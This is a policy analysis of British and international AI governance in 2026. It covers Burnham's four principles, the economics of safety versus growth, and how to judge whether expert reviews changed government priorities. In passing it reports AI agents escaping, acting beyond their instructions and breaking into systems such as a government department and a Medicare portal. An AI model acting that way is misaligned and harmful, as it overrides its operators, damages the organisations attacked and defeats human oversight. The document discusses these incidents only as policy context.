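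10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists the four principles that he wants other countries to accept:

1. People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public, and stays out of the hands of those who would misuse it.

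Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He admitted that the world could not wait that long to act, so the institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. Britain will also offer the institute's expertise to other countries.

A G20 agreement would need American support to have much effect on frontier AI, and President Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* quotes him saying in September that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. G20 members might agree on general principles, but Burnham's second and third principles would require companies to hand over information and access, which a reluctant government would probably resist.

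### What the government had decided by December

The firmest decisions were about money and the organisation of government. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but Downing Street did not say how much would go to testing. Even a tenth of the total would equal about three-quarters of the institute's annual budget.

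Burnham had also created the Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and ordered an urgent investigation into the cause of the attack on the work and pensions department, a rapid review of cyber defences in every department, and an "expert-led" review of the lessons for the rest of government. He asked the work and pensions department itself to take the last review forward, so the review's independence will depend on who leads it and whether the findings are published.

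Most of the measures directed at AI companies were requests. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the institute. The institute also planned to draft voluntary standards for how companies monitor advanced models, what they disclose about automated research and how they manage risk.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will create legal duties, but mainly for organisations other than government departments. It requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, brings data centres and IT contractors under the rules, and raises fines. Although the November attack hit a government department, ministers promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the bill should cover government services. Downing Street did not repeat October's suggestion that the bill might cover near misses involving AI.

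None of these decisions required a frontier developer to submit a model for testing, report an escaped agent or delay a release. In the year since the LabourList article, the government had given frontier safety more money, a more senior minister and much more of the prime minister's time, but it had not introduced the promised bill.

### Why ministers changed course

Ministers have given their own reasons. In October Narayan cited deepfakes, cyber attacks and agents that could act beyond their instructions. Downing Street attributed Burnham's November warning to his recent conversations with the institute and the leaders of AI companies. It also cited the attack on the work and pensions department as evidence that Britain needed better protection at home. Neither Narayan's statement nor Downing Street's announcement mentions the human rights report or "Guardrails for growth". Ministers had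 little reason to hide the influence of a committee with a Labour majority, although governments don't always credit their critics.

The incidents explain the timing better than anything else. Ministers had been able to consult the institute since they took office, and MI5 had warned them about loss of control in October 2025, but they did little more about the risk until agents began to attack real organisations. The measures also fit this explanation, since much of what the government announced in October and November was cyber defence, a natural response to a series of hacks.

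Cyber attacks don't explain why Burnham spoke mainly about AI that improves itself. A criminal who uses AI to break into a department is a different problem from a system that nobody can control, and the government has not said that the November attack involved a rogue agent. The rise in reported attacks is also hard to interpret, because Burnham didn't say how many reports came from public organisations and how many from private ones, and victims may have become more likely to suspect AI after months of news about it.

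The institute's advice better explains that part of his message. Burnham quoted its letter at length, and the standards he promised were close to those its directors had planned. But the letter came too late to have caused the October measures or the Budget money. He quoted it the day after it was dated and asked the institute to publish it, so officials may have written it partly to support an announcement he had already decided to make. The institute's earlier work and a minister who understood it probably mattered more. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Narayan had raised everyone's understanding of AI "far beyond where it was just a few months ago".

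Company heads influenced both the institute's evidence and its access to new models. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November, and much of the institute's evidence on automated research came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October Narayan had described talks with developers at Dumfries House in Scotland, hosted by the King, and at the United Nations in New York as part of the effort to keep that access. Companies may prefer voluntary arrangements like these to a law, although at least one was publicly asking for more regulation than Burnham offered. In November Amodei had proposed principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

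The committees have had less visible effect so far. The human rights committee asked for a bill in September, but the measures ministers announced a month later did not include one. Burnham's principles on incident reports and independent checks resemble the proposals in "Guardrails for growth", and his compact resembles its convention. However, "Guardrails for growth" and Burnham's proposals came only 12 days apart, and Amodei and the Australian government had recently put forward some of the same ideas.

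Parliament probably had more influence through its questions. Byrne got a public explanation of which models the institute had been unable to test, and Burnham's appearance before the committee chairs meant he needed something to say about AI by a fixed date. *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026) followed the same day. Ministers will have to say in their reply to "Guardrails for growth" whether they intend to introduce the bill.

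## Does safety compete with growth and adoption, or make them possible?

In "Guardrails for growth", the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that Britain can get the full benefit of AI only by spreading it through the economy, which won't happen if people don't trust it. Escaped agents had damaged that trust, so frontier safety became part of growth policy. Other reviewers assume instead that each new rule reduces growth somewhat. Some expect safety testing to become an industry, and others worry that frontier risks distract governments from harms people already suffer.

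### What the growth might be worth

The committee relied on an estimate that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. The estimate comes from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). The paper is by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but does not necessarily represent the OECD's official view.

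The estimated productivity gain for each sector is the product of three numbers: how much AI improves performance on a task, the share of tasks it can help with, and the share of firms that will use it in their core business. The first number is 30%, an average of the three most precise experimental results. If AI can help with half of a sector's tasks and 60% of its firms adopt it, productivity rises by about 9% over the decade (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6).

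Britain does well in these calculations because about 23% of its economy is in the five sectors most exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services, compared with around 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan. The economists' estimates range from a case where AI spreads as slowly as electricity did and can do only what the language models of 2023 could do, to one where it spreads as fast as mobile phones did and people have built extra software on those models. They had no comparable figures for British adoption, so they estimated them from the country's skills, digital infrastructure and mix of industries.

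The committee converted the top of the range into "up to £38 billion" of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Its figures imply that the British economy produces about £2.9 trillion a year. An extra 1.3% of that is about £38 billion, the gain in the first year. Compounded over ten years, the same annual gain makes the economy 13.8% larger than it would otherwise have been (1.013¹⁰ ≈ 1.138), which is about £400 billion.

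The next table repeats the calculation for the bottom of the range and for three other estimates. Two of these come from Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026), which reports on European Central Bank (ECB) research. Most of the other estimates were made for other economies, so the calculations only illustrate what those estimates would mean for an economy of Britain's size.

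| Estimate | Added growth a year | Extra output in the first year | Extra annual output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, whose method the OECD economists adapted | 0.1 points | £3 billion | £29 billion |
| ECB research on the euro area | 0.35 points | £10 billion | £103 billion |
| Filippucci and colleagues, slow adoption | 0.4 points | £12 billion | £118 billion |
| Filippucci and colleagues, rapid adoption | 1.3 points | £38 billion | £400 billion |
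| Highest estimate the ECB researchers cite | 3.4 points | £99 billion | £1.15 trillion |

The largest estimate is about 40 times the smallest, so a reviewer can support almost any level of ambition by choosing among them. Australia's Productivity Commission made a fairly restrained forecast of 4.3% over a decade, or about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is close to the OECD economists' slow scenario for Britain.

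The committee also simplified its calculation in two ways. It applied a gain in labour productivity directly to the whole economy, which works only if total hours worked stay the same. If AI puts many people out of work, output per hour could rise much faster than total output. The committee also left out growth from other causes. If the economy would have grown by 1.5% a year anyway, the gap after ten years would be about £457 billion.

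More importantly for safety policy, the estimates leave out the costs of accidents, cyber attacks and other harm from AI. They also leave out the abilities of models built since 2023, the models that frontier rules would cover. The £400 billion therefore does not measure what Britain would lose by regulating frontier AI or gain by making it safer.

The OECD estimated in December 2026 that AI adoption to date could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to multifactor productivity growth, but said these gains had not yet fully appeared in economic data, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

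### Do safety rules cost growth?

Daniel Debow bluntly told Canada's AI minister that new regulations could stifle adoption, and Australia's Productivity Commission made the same argument more carefully. Compliance has fixed costs, which burden small firms most. Companies can also avoid the rules by training or launching their models in another country. Delay is expensive too, because productivity gains compound. If rules delayed all of AI's gains by one year, Britain's annual output at the end of the decade would be between £12 billion and £42 billion lower, based on the OECD economists' range.

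A frontier rule would be unlikely to cause a delay like that, since a firm waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. But Filippucci and colleagues list access to the world's most advanced models as a condition for the gains, so a country that developers avoided for years could lose substantial gains. Even so, avoiding regulation did not guarantee access. Britain had no binding frontier rules in September 2026, when Anthropic was keeping Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States.

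The burden of fixed compliance costs depends heavily on which companies a law covers. Suppose a developer needs 20 extra people to comply, at $400,000 each per year. The total of $8 million would be 1.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the strictest duties in California's SB 53. For a start-up with revenue of $10 million, it would be 80%. This is a good argument for exempting small companies, but a much weaker one against regulating large developers, most of which already employ safety teams.

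California's SB 53 is the closest thing to a test of whether rules on frontier AI drive investment away. It took effect in January 2026, and the state still attracted about 90% of American venture capital for AI that year. The law is mild and investors may react slowly, so this doesn't show that a stricter law would be harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic's evidence to the Australian inquiry also suggests that they would not leave a country over a duty to report incidents.

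In surveys of what stops firms from using AI, regulation appears but seldom ranks near the top. In an OECD survey of employers presented by Pearson (2025), 22% named government regulation as a barrier, compared with 55% who named high costs and 42% who named a lack of skills. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, in which 7.5% of firms with 50 to 249 employees cited unclear legal consequences and 10.5% cited a lack of expertise.

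Firms that complain about unclear regulation may want more regulation. One British retailer interviewed for DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) had seen regulation discussed in the news and complained that "currently there really isn't any". Others asked for clear rules and official standards. *The Adoption Decade* (2026), by the CBI, a business lobby group, and Oliver Wyman, also lists "uncertain regulatory routes" among the practical barriers to adoption. A government could remove that uncertainty either by passing a clear law or by promising not to pass one.

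ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK’s strategic approach to AI* (2024), a policy brief from the University of Cambridge, makes a similar case. Its four lead authors, who include Neil Lawrence and the economist Diane Coyle, argue that predictable rules help innovators and give the public confidence. They recommended an analysis of gaps and overlaps in British regulation. The Productivity Commission wanted much the same exercise in Australia, but mainly to prevent unnecessary rules.

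### Does a lack of trust hold people back?

Safety can speed up adoption only if distrust is keeping people from using AI and safety measures address the reasons for that distrust. The committee relied on both claims, as did the Canadian government in "AI for All".

DSIT's researchers telephoned 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. Only 16% used AI. When the researchers asked what had stood in the way, 71% of firms said they had not identified a use for it, 60% said they lacked skills and 22% said they had ethical concerns. Of the firms with ethical concerns, 80% rated them as a significant barrier, which is about 18% of all firms. Lack of skills was a significant barrier for 36% of all firms, and not having a use for AI was one for 44%. DSIT describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier because it compares ratings only among the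 firms that reported each barrier.

Surveys of individuals give similar results, although their figures on privacy and security differ. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) found that 64% of Europeans who didn't use generative AI mainly saw no need for it, and only 7% gave privacy or security as their main reason. The survey covered about 330,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools*. But INE, Spain's statistics office, found that 44% of non-users were concerned about privacy, security or protection. Its percentages add up to far more than 100, so people could evidently give several reasons.

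The technology news site DIGIT reports a YouGov survey in which a similarly high share (49%) of small British firms that did not plan to use AI cited data privacy and security. Privacy therefore seems to be a common worry but seldom the deciding one. In the table, a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Survey | Who answered | No need or use | Lack of skills or knowledge | Privacy, security or ethics |
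|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2025 | British firms | 71% | 60% | 22% (ethics) |
| Markeviciute, using 2025 data | EU firms with 50–249 employees | 2% | 11% | 8% (data protection), 3% (ethics) |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU residents who don't use generative AI, main reason only | 64% | 14% | 7% |
| INE | Spanish residents who don't use generative AI, several reasons | 67% | 43% | 44% |
| DIGIT, reporting YouGov | Small British firms with no plans to use AI | – | – | 49% (data privacy and security), 19% (ethics) |

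These surveys can all undercount distrust, because someone who distrusts AI may never look into what it could do for them, and then tell an interviewer that they don't need it. Some of the 64% may be sceptics like this, but there would have to be a lot of them for distrust to be the main obstacle.

Adoption has also grown while opinions of AI stayed flat or worsened. Using a monthly survey of about 20,000 people in 11 euro area countries, the ECB researchers found that the share of workers using AI in their jobs rose from 41% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, while the share with a positive view of it slipped from 43% to 41%. Canadian firms also adopted AI quickly, even though half of Canadians saw it as a threat to humanity. People often use technology they have doubts about, especially when their employer or their competitors already use it.

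The larger problem is getting firms to use AI for more than occasional tasks. The OECD's December outlook draws on a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, in which 60% to 75% of adults in most OECD and G20 countries used generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% used it for work every day. The OECD expects progress to take time because firms have to experiment, reorganise production and make other investments. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, based on a survey of 1,320 small British firms, found that the barriers were cost, skills and a need for proof that AI works.

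### Would frontier safety create that trust?

The firms in DSIT's 100 follow-up interviews mostly took "safe" AI to mean that their data was secure and that a person checked the results. They also worried about accuracy. One small retailer said that AI had given out false information and caused problems with refunds. A government test of whether the underlying model can help someone make a biological weapon would not address that retailer's problem. Most firms said their concerns about trust had not stopped or delayed their use of AI.

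Some proposals for frontier AI would help ordinary users more directly. An architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design, and the committee wanted clearer liability along the whole supply chain. Independent checks of companies' claims could also give small firms some of the proof they want, if the checks covered the products those firms buy.

The overlap is probably greatest for AI agents. Firms in the DSIT survey reported more trouble with agents than with any other kind of AI, and only 7% of AI users had adopted them. A company that lets an agent make payments or handle customer records needs to know that the agent will stay within its instructions, and frontier safety researchers want to know the same thing. The survey ended more than a year before the escapes of summer 2026, so it can't show how much those incidents affected demand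 for agents.

The trust argument is stronger when it treats safety as insurance. Adoption may grow without much help from safety policy until a severe accident frightens customers or forces a government to shut systems down. LabourList's *Trust, not speed, will decide whether Britain’s AI ambitions succeed* gives a smaller example. After X's chatbot, Grok, created sexual images of people without their consent, the article argued that a loss of trust makes people suspicious even of legitimate uses. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures on whether anyone stopped using other AI products. The insurance argument is also less likely to persuade a minister, because the benefit is that a crisis doesn't happen.

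### Can safety be an industry?

Britain might also make money from safety itself. The ai@cam brief presents AI assurance as one of four possible futures for Britain, one that would bring "market leadership in an emerging sector". The committee also thought Britain's researchers and start-ups could make it the world's leading exporter of assurance. It valued AI's overall effect at up to £400 billion, but in the same paragraph said only that assurance "could become a valuable source of economic growth".

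The argument that safety testing adds to growth is strongest when testers sell their services abroad. When a British developer pays a British tester, the fee is income for one firm and a cost for the other, so the country gains only if the test prevents a loss or helps to sell the product. An American developer's fee would be new income for Britain. But most frontier developers are American, and private British testers could face the same reluctance in Washington that the UK AI Security Institute has reportedly faced.

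Demand would also depend on regulation. California left audits out of SB 53, so developers there can decide how much outside testing to buy. Australia's promise of independent evaluations could create more work, although officials expected the state's own institute to supply the evaluators. A country that wants a large private assurance industry probably has to require assurance and then accept some of the costs that opponents of regulation complain about.

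The British government has taken the idea seriously but hasn't invested much in it. In September 2025 DSIT published a roadmap for third-party assurance. According to LabourList, it raises questions about which skills and certificates assurers should have and who is qualified to check an AI system. DSIT's £11 million fund for innovation in assurance is reasonable for a young industry but far too small to suggest that ministers expect a major export.

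A commercial assurance industry could also neglect severe risks. A hospital will pay to learn whether a diagnostic tool works on its patients, and a bank will pay for testing that helps it avoid a fine for discrimination. Neither has much reason to pay for research on whether a future model could escape human control. A government that relied on the market for safety would probably get plenty of product testing but much less of the work that the UK AI Security Institute does.

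### Does frontier risk crowd out present harms?

France's Artificial Intelligence Commission complained that existential risk had dominated the Bletchley summit, and Canadian civil liberties groups accused their government of ignoring known harms. Governments have limited staff and parliamentary time, so a possible catastrophe can easily draw attention away from people already harmed, such as a job applicant whom a faulty system has rejected. Some companies may prefer to discuss future dangers because that costs them less than fixing the products they already sell.

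The public's own concerns give this argument some support. The ai@cam brief draws on discussions held in Liverpool and Cambridge in September 2024 and on a review of earlier ones. People worried about privacy, jobs, the loss of human contact and whether they could challenge a decision, and they often asked who would benefit. The brief's list of common concerns does not include AI escaping human control, but the discussions took place nearly two years before agents began to attack outside organisations.

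Budgets give some support to the view that AI safety work takes resources from problems such as discrimination. The UK AI Security Institute is well funded and no longer works on bias. But discrimination and privacy have their own regulators, and a fair comparison would have to include their budgets. Many of the institute's technical staff came from companies that build frontier models, so few of them would otherwise have been investigating unfair hiring.

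Legislation is the clearest evidence against the idea that attention to frontier AI crowds out action on present harms. Canada acted on several present harms but proposed no duty to test frontier models, and Britain had still not introduced its frontier bill by December 2026. Australia did shelve its guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, but it did so 11 months before ministers promised duties for frontier developers. In that case, people concerned about present harms lost out to growth policy.

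Many measures would serve both causes. Whistleblowers can report a discriminatory product as well as a dangerous experiment, and clearer liability would help victims of either. The two causes compete more directly when a new regulator has to decide whom to hire first.

### Severe risk as a reason of its own

A government can also decide to prevent severe harm even if doing so has no effect on adoption. AI can hurt people who don't use it, such as a patient whose hospital suffers an AI-enabled attack. Customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers, and developers don't bear the full cost of a disaster. Economists call such costs externalities, a standard reason for regulation.

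Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of an AI disaster that would cost Britain £1 trillion, which is an average loss of £1 billion a year. If the UK AI Security Institute's work reduced that chance by a tenth, it would prevent an average of £100 million of damage a year, more than the institute's budget of about £66 million. The work would be worth paying for even if no company adopted AI any sooner because of it. The calculation also leaves out the deaths from such a disaster, which would matter more to most people than the money.

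Nobody knows the true probability, so someone could invent one to justify almost any spending on safety. If the chance were one in 100,000, the same work would prevent only £1 million of damage a year on average, and the institute would look like a poor investment. But reviewers accept great uncertainty about growth, where published estimates for the next decade range from 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points a year. It would be inconsistent to use those estimates in a growth plan and dismiss severe risks because they are hard to quantify.

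Reviews with an economic remit, such as Clifford's, seldom make this argument, mostly because they aren't asked to. Preventing a catastrophe doesn't show up in growth figures, and the economists and investors who lead such reviews usually cannot estimate how likely one is.

Reviewers may also leave the argument out for tactical reasons. A minister who wants growth will more readily accept that safety builds trust than that it deserves money whatever happens to the economy. Appealing to trust can work, as it may have for the British institute in 2025, but it ties the case for safety to a claim that current surveys support only weakly. If adoption keeps rising while trust falls, a finance ministry could reasonably conclude that growth doesn't depend on the safety work it has been funding.

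"Guardrails for growth" treats safety both as a goal in itself and as a condition for benefiting from AI. The committee cites MI5's warning that hostile groups are interested in using AI for attacks and biological weapons, which is a reason to act whether or not British firms adopt more AI. But it opens its chapter on these dangers by saying that the benefits of AI depend on trust.

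## How can we tell whether a review changed a government's priorities?

A minister may accept every recommendation in a review because it persuaded him that AI safety is worth funding, or because he already thought so. The published response would look the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what the government would have done without the review, which nobody can observe. Researchers who study parliamentary committees and commissions have worked on this problem for decades, and much of what they have learned applies to AI.

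### Why acceptance rates mislead

The share of recommendations that a government accepts is a poor measure of a review's influence. Ministers tend to choose reviewers they expect to agree with, as Gordon Brown did when he preferred Derek Wanless to Adair Turner. Reviewers who want results often leave out proposals they expect ministers to refuse. Some recommendations also describe things the government was going to do anyway.

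Suppose a review makes 10 recommendations, and the government had already planned eight of them. Ministers accept those eight and one more. The acceptance rate is 90%, but the review has changed at most one decision. Another review makes 10 recommendations that ministers had never considered, and they accept four. Its acceptance rate is only 40%, but it may have changed four decisions.

Governments also choose when to hold a review. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, which uses Chilean data from 1990 to 2022, argues that governments appoint expert commissions partly to manage blame after critical events, but refrain when giving experts authority looks too risky. British governments have decided in a similar way whether to hold inquiries into public crises. A minister who wanted a review mainly to manage blame has less reason to carry out its recommendations, even after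 accepting them.

*Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, is the best-known attempt to measure the influence of House of Commons select committees, which examine government departments. Russell and Benton traced recommendations from seven committees between 1997 and 2010 and interviewed people involved. Ministers accepted about 40% of the recommendations and carried out a similar share. About a third of the recommendations for major policy changes succeeded.

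Russell and Benton thought that these figures missed much of the committees' influence. Committees could also draw attention to a neglected subject, bring evidence together or help settle a dispute. Officials sometimes prepared a policy more carefully because they expected to defend it in front of MPs. That can happen before a committee has written anything, so counting recommendations would miss it. Andy Burnham's appearance before the Liaison Committee in November 2026 may have had this effect.

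A committee's influence also depends on its subject. Between 2010 and 2015, the Justice Committee influenced penal policy mostly through inquiries that covered niche topics or where it took the initiative, and had less effect on the government's flagship reforms. This suggests that, on AI, MPs may find it easier to change how companies report incidents than to persuade ministers to abandon a growth plan.

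### What makes a commission influential?

The most thorough statistical work is on American commissions. Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, analysed all 51 that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He expected them to have more effect if they followed a crisis, had a narrow mandate, or were created by the executive branch rather than Congress. He also tested whether expertise makes a commission influential.

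He measured influence in two ways, according to reviews of his book by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*. He checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 scored 4.61, the highest score the reviewers mention, while one on women in the armed forces scored 1.33.

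Tama concluded that commissions do more than their reputation suggests, particularly after a crisis. Political credibility mattered more than technical expertise. It also helped if the members were unanimous and kept campaigning after they reported. If the same is true of AI, a panel of respected former ministers from rival parties might achieve more than a panel of leading computer scientists, even if the scientists wrote a better report.

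An obvious weakness of the ratings is that people who spent a year on a commission may overestimate what it achieved. The reviewer Loch Johnson warned that the ratings could lead to debatable rankings, though he had worked for one of the commissions himself. Another reviewer, Erik Dahl, noted that Tama counts a commission as successful if a government adopts new laws or policies because of it, even if these do no good. That is a low standard for judging security policy, but a reasonable one for telling whether a review changed a government's priorities.

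The finding about crises is harder to interpret because a crisis can both lead to a commission and push a government to act. Commissions and government action would therefore tend to occur together even if the commissions contributed nothing. Tama's statistics compare commissions with one another and include no crises without a commission. He used case studies to examine whether commissions caused the changes that followed. The same difficulty arises with Australia's joint committee, which began work in August 2026, shortly before ministers learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

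### What the newer AI studies measure

Recent studies of AI advice have mostly examined what advisers wrote or how governments consulted people. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports by AI committees in 18 American states. For each sector, a report scored zero if it left out AI's benefits, one if it mentioned them briefly and two if it discussed them properly. The study scored risks the same way. Across all 18 reports, the benefits of AI in government services scored 30 out of a possible 36, and the risks 21. In health, the scores were 23 and 17.

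None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, although 48% of the sources in a large database of research on AI risks did. Two or three of the reports (13%) covered cyber attacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research sources. The comparison is a little unfair, because the database draws on documents that set out to classify risks, and the committees wrote between 2020 and 2025, before AI agents began attacking outside organisations. Still, governments are unlikely to have got much advice on loss of control from these committees.

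Migineishvili and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have helped, but legislators who worry about AI are more likely both to set up a committee and to pass a law, so the link could exist even if the committees didn't influence any votes.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. These were not independent reviews, but they raise the same question of whether advice changed anything. Colombia's science ministry took comments for just over a week in early 2024, received 73 responses and published its final plan six days later. The ministry claimed that the public had improved the text, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the final plan had the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry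 told them it had incorporated relevant contributions.

One study concluded that none of three governments had changed policy in response to comments on AI. The case is strong for Colombia but weaker for Australia, where officials received 510 submissions and linked some of them to specific measures, including a temporary expert group on guardrails. A lack of documents also doesn't prove that officials ignored the comments, because many governments don't record why they changed a policy's wording.

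### Policy windows and slow influence

A good proposal can fail for years and then become law in a few weeks. The American political scientist John Kingdon attributed this to policy windows, short periods in which people recognise a problem, have a proposal ready and find politicians willing to act. If any of the three is missing, change usually has to wait.

Measuring a review's influence too early can miss its later effects. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) describes a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, which in January 2001 warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a new homeland security agency. The new administration largely ignored it, and an assessment that August would have found almost no influence. After the attacks in September, a Senate committee called both men to testify, its chairman introduced a bill based on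 their main proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security was created in November 2002.

Routine legislation can also give reviewers an opportunity to get their recommendations adopted. Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* notes that Congress enacted 25 recommendations from a cybersecurity commission through a single annual defence bill. Reviewers who know such a bill is coming can draft clauses for it in advance, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did.

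A review's timing affects its influence. Australia's joint committee sent its early advice six days after questioning OpenAI, while ministers were still deciding how to respond to the Medicare breach. The Senate committee had recommended a law on high-risk AI in 2024, when ministers were under no pressure from a comparable incident to pass one. Timing probably explains more of the difference in the two reports' influence than any difference in quality does.

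Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, found that officials seldom apply a study's findings directly to a decision. More often, its ideas gradually shape how they understand a problem, and they may later forget where the ideas came from. A review could influence a government in this way even if ministers rejected every recommendation, for example by persuading officials to think of an escaped AI agent as an industrial accident rather than a software fault.

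Slow influence is real, but it is easy to claim because nobody can disprove it. Glenn Hastedt, another of the reviewers writing with Holsti and colleagues, traces the idea of a Director of National Intelligence, which the commission on the 2001 attacks made famous, at least as far back as a 1971 report. One of the commission's leaders had backed the idea before the commission began. The 1971 report may have changed how people in Washington thought about intelligence for three decades, or several people may have independently had the same fairly obvious idea.

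### A test in four questions

The following questions won't prove that a review caused a decision, but they can rule out some claims and make others more believable.

1. **Was the measure absent from earlier plans?** Manifestos, budgets, speeches and consultation papers from before the review can answer this. If ministers had already promised the measure, the review can at most have sped it up or kept it alive.
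2. **Does the final text follow the review's wording?** Unusual phrases, numbers and definitions are the best evidence. A common term is weak evidence. Canadian, British and Australian documents all discuss reporting AI incidents, but that doesn't mean that one copied another.
3. **Did officials cite the review when deciding?** A private memo written before the decision would be better evidence than a speech made afterwards, because ministers like to credit reviewers they chose and have less reason to credit their critics.
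4. **Did similar governments without such a review act differently?** If they did the same thing at about the same time, a shared cause is more likely. No two governments are alike, however, and one may copy another that did have a review.

Similar wording can also mislead when officials help to shape the review, as they did with Britain's healthcare commission, because a shared phrase may have come from the government.

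### Did the 2025 Action Plan cause Britain's turn from safety to growth?

One part of this claim is that Matt Clifford's plan made growth the centre of British AI policy, and the other is that it pushed safety aside.

The government's general turn towards growth came before Clifford's plan. Ministers had given his review a growth remit and softened their promise of a frontier AI bill before he recommended anything. Some of the plan's growth measures may well have been new, though, such as the state unit that invests in frontier companies.

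The wording of the government's response follows the plan closely on growth and sometimes repeats Clifford's phrases. This is only moderate evidence of influence, because officials had months to work on both documents. On safety, ministers followed his advice to expand the institute, but they departed from his text by delaying frontier rules and renaming the institute.

Ministers often cited the plan when they announced data centres, computing power and adoption programmes. They don't seem to have publicly cited it as a reason for delaying the bill or renaming the institute. They would have had little reason to, because the plan supported neither decision.

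**Similar governments.** Canada's government moved away from a broad AI law before its task force had given any advice, so it didn't need a new growth review to prompt the move, though Evan Solomon could have read Clifford's plan by then. Australia is better evidence for the claim. Its government proposed mandatory guardrails when it had no growth review of its own, then paused them a few months after the Productivity Commission advised it to. But a new industry minister had also taken over, so the Australian case is suggestive at best.

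The claim fails on the first question, and the Australian evidence is too weak to change that. The plan probably turned an existing preference for growth into a list of programmes with deadlines and staff, and it may have drawn officials away from the bill. A document showing that Kyle's department had a consultation ready in autumn 2024 and set it aside to work on the plan would greatly strengthen the second part of the claim.

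### The cases side by side

The table shows where things stood in early December 2026. It includes California, although it is a state rather than a country, because its review led to binding rules on frontier AI. The last column gives the most plausible reason, other than the review, for what each government did or failed to do.

| Review | Remit | Main safety proposal | Response | Delivery | Strongest rival explanation |
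|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: AI commission, 2024 | Put France at the front of the AI revolution | Evaluation of AI systems, for €15 million | A 2025 strategy with many of the same subjects | A small safety institute | France had already joined an international promise to cooperate through such institutes |
| Britain: AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | Growth, productivity and adoption | Grow the institute and act quickly on frontier rules | Agreement, and a promise to consult on a bill | £240 million for the institute, but no bill | Ministers had chosen growth before the review, and later feared upsetting Washington |
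| Britain: human rights committee, 2026 | Human rights and the regulation of AI | An AI law and a single independent regulator | A set of AI measures a month later, without a bill | No new duties on developers | AI agents' attacks that summer |
| Britain: "Guardrails for growth", 2026 | AI, business and the workforce | A safety and security bill, with a separate regulator | Due in January 2027 | Too early to judge | The same attacks, and the institute's advice to Burnham |
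| Canada: AI Strategy Task Force, 2025–26 | A national strategy, under eight themes | Security terms and incident reports for large models, from one member | Money for the institute, but no such duties | A consultation on incident reporting | AI incidents in 2026 |
| Australia: Senate committee, 2024 | Opportunities and impacts of AI | A law on high-risk uses that covers general-purpose models | A general reply after 16 months | A safety institute, but no such law | The industry department was already working on guardrails, then a new minister shelved them |
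| Australia: Productivity Commission, 2025 | Reforms that raise productivity | New rules only where existing law has a clear gap | A pause in work on guardrails | Reliance on existing law | The change of industry minister |
| Australia: joint committee, 2026 | Several questions, including whether existing law was adequate | Independent experts inside leading AI companies | A promise of six duties and a regulator | No draft law yet | The Medicare breach |
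| United States: National Security Commission on AI, 2018–21 | AI and national security, including military risks and ethics | Safeguards on the government's own use of AI | Several of its wider recommendations in defence bills | Mostly changes to defence and investment | Congress already wanted to stay ahead of China |
| California: frontier AI working group, 2024–25 | Guardrails against material risks | Disclosure, incident reports and outside assessment | Governor Newsom signed SB 53 | Binding rules from January 2026, without compulsory audits | Senator Wiener's bill came before the group's draft |

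The evidence from California is stronger on the second question than on the first. SB 53 repeats several of the working group's sentences, but Scott Wiener's bill came before the group's draft.

The case for the Productivity Commission's influence is stronger on the first question, since pausing the guardrails reversed the government's earlier plan. But ministers never had to say whether they would have paused them without its advice, and businesses had been asking for much the same thing.

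### What the evidence can't settle

Ten reviews are too few for a statistical analysis like Tama's, especially when they differ so much. The Californian group had a narrower remit than Canada's task force, a pending bill, and a governor who had just vetoed another one. Any of these differences could explain why California ended up with binding rules and Canada did not. Studying more countries would help, particularly ones that had a serious AI incident but no review.

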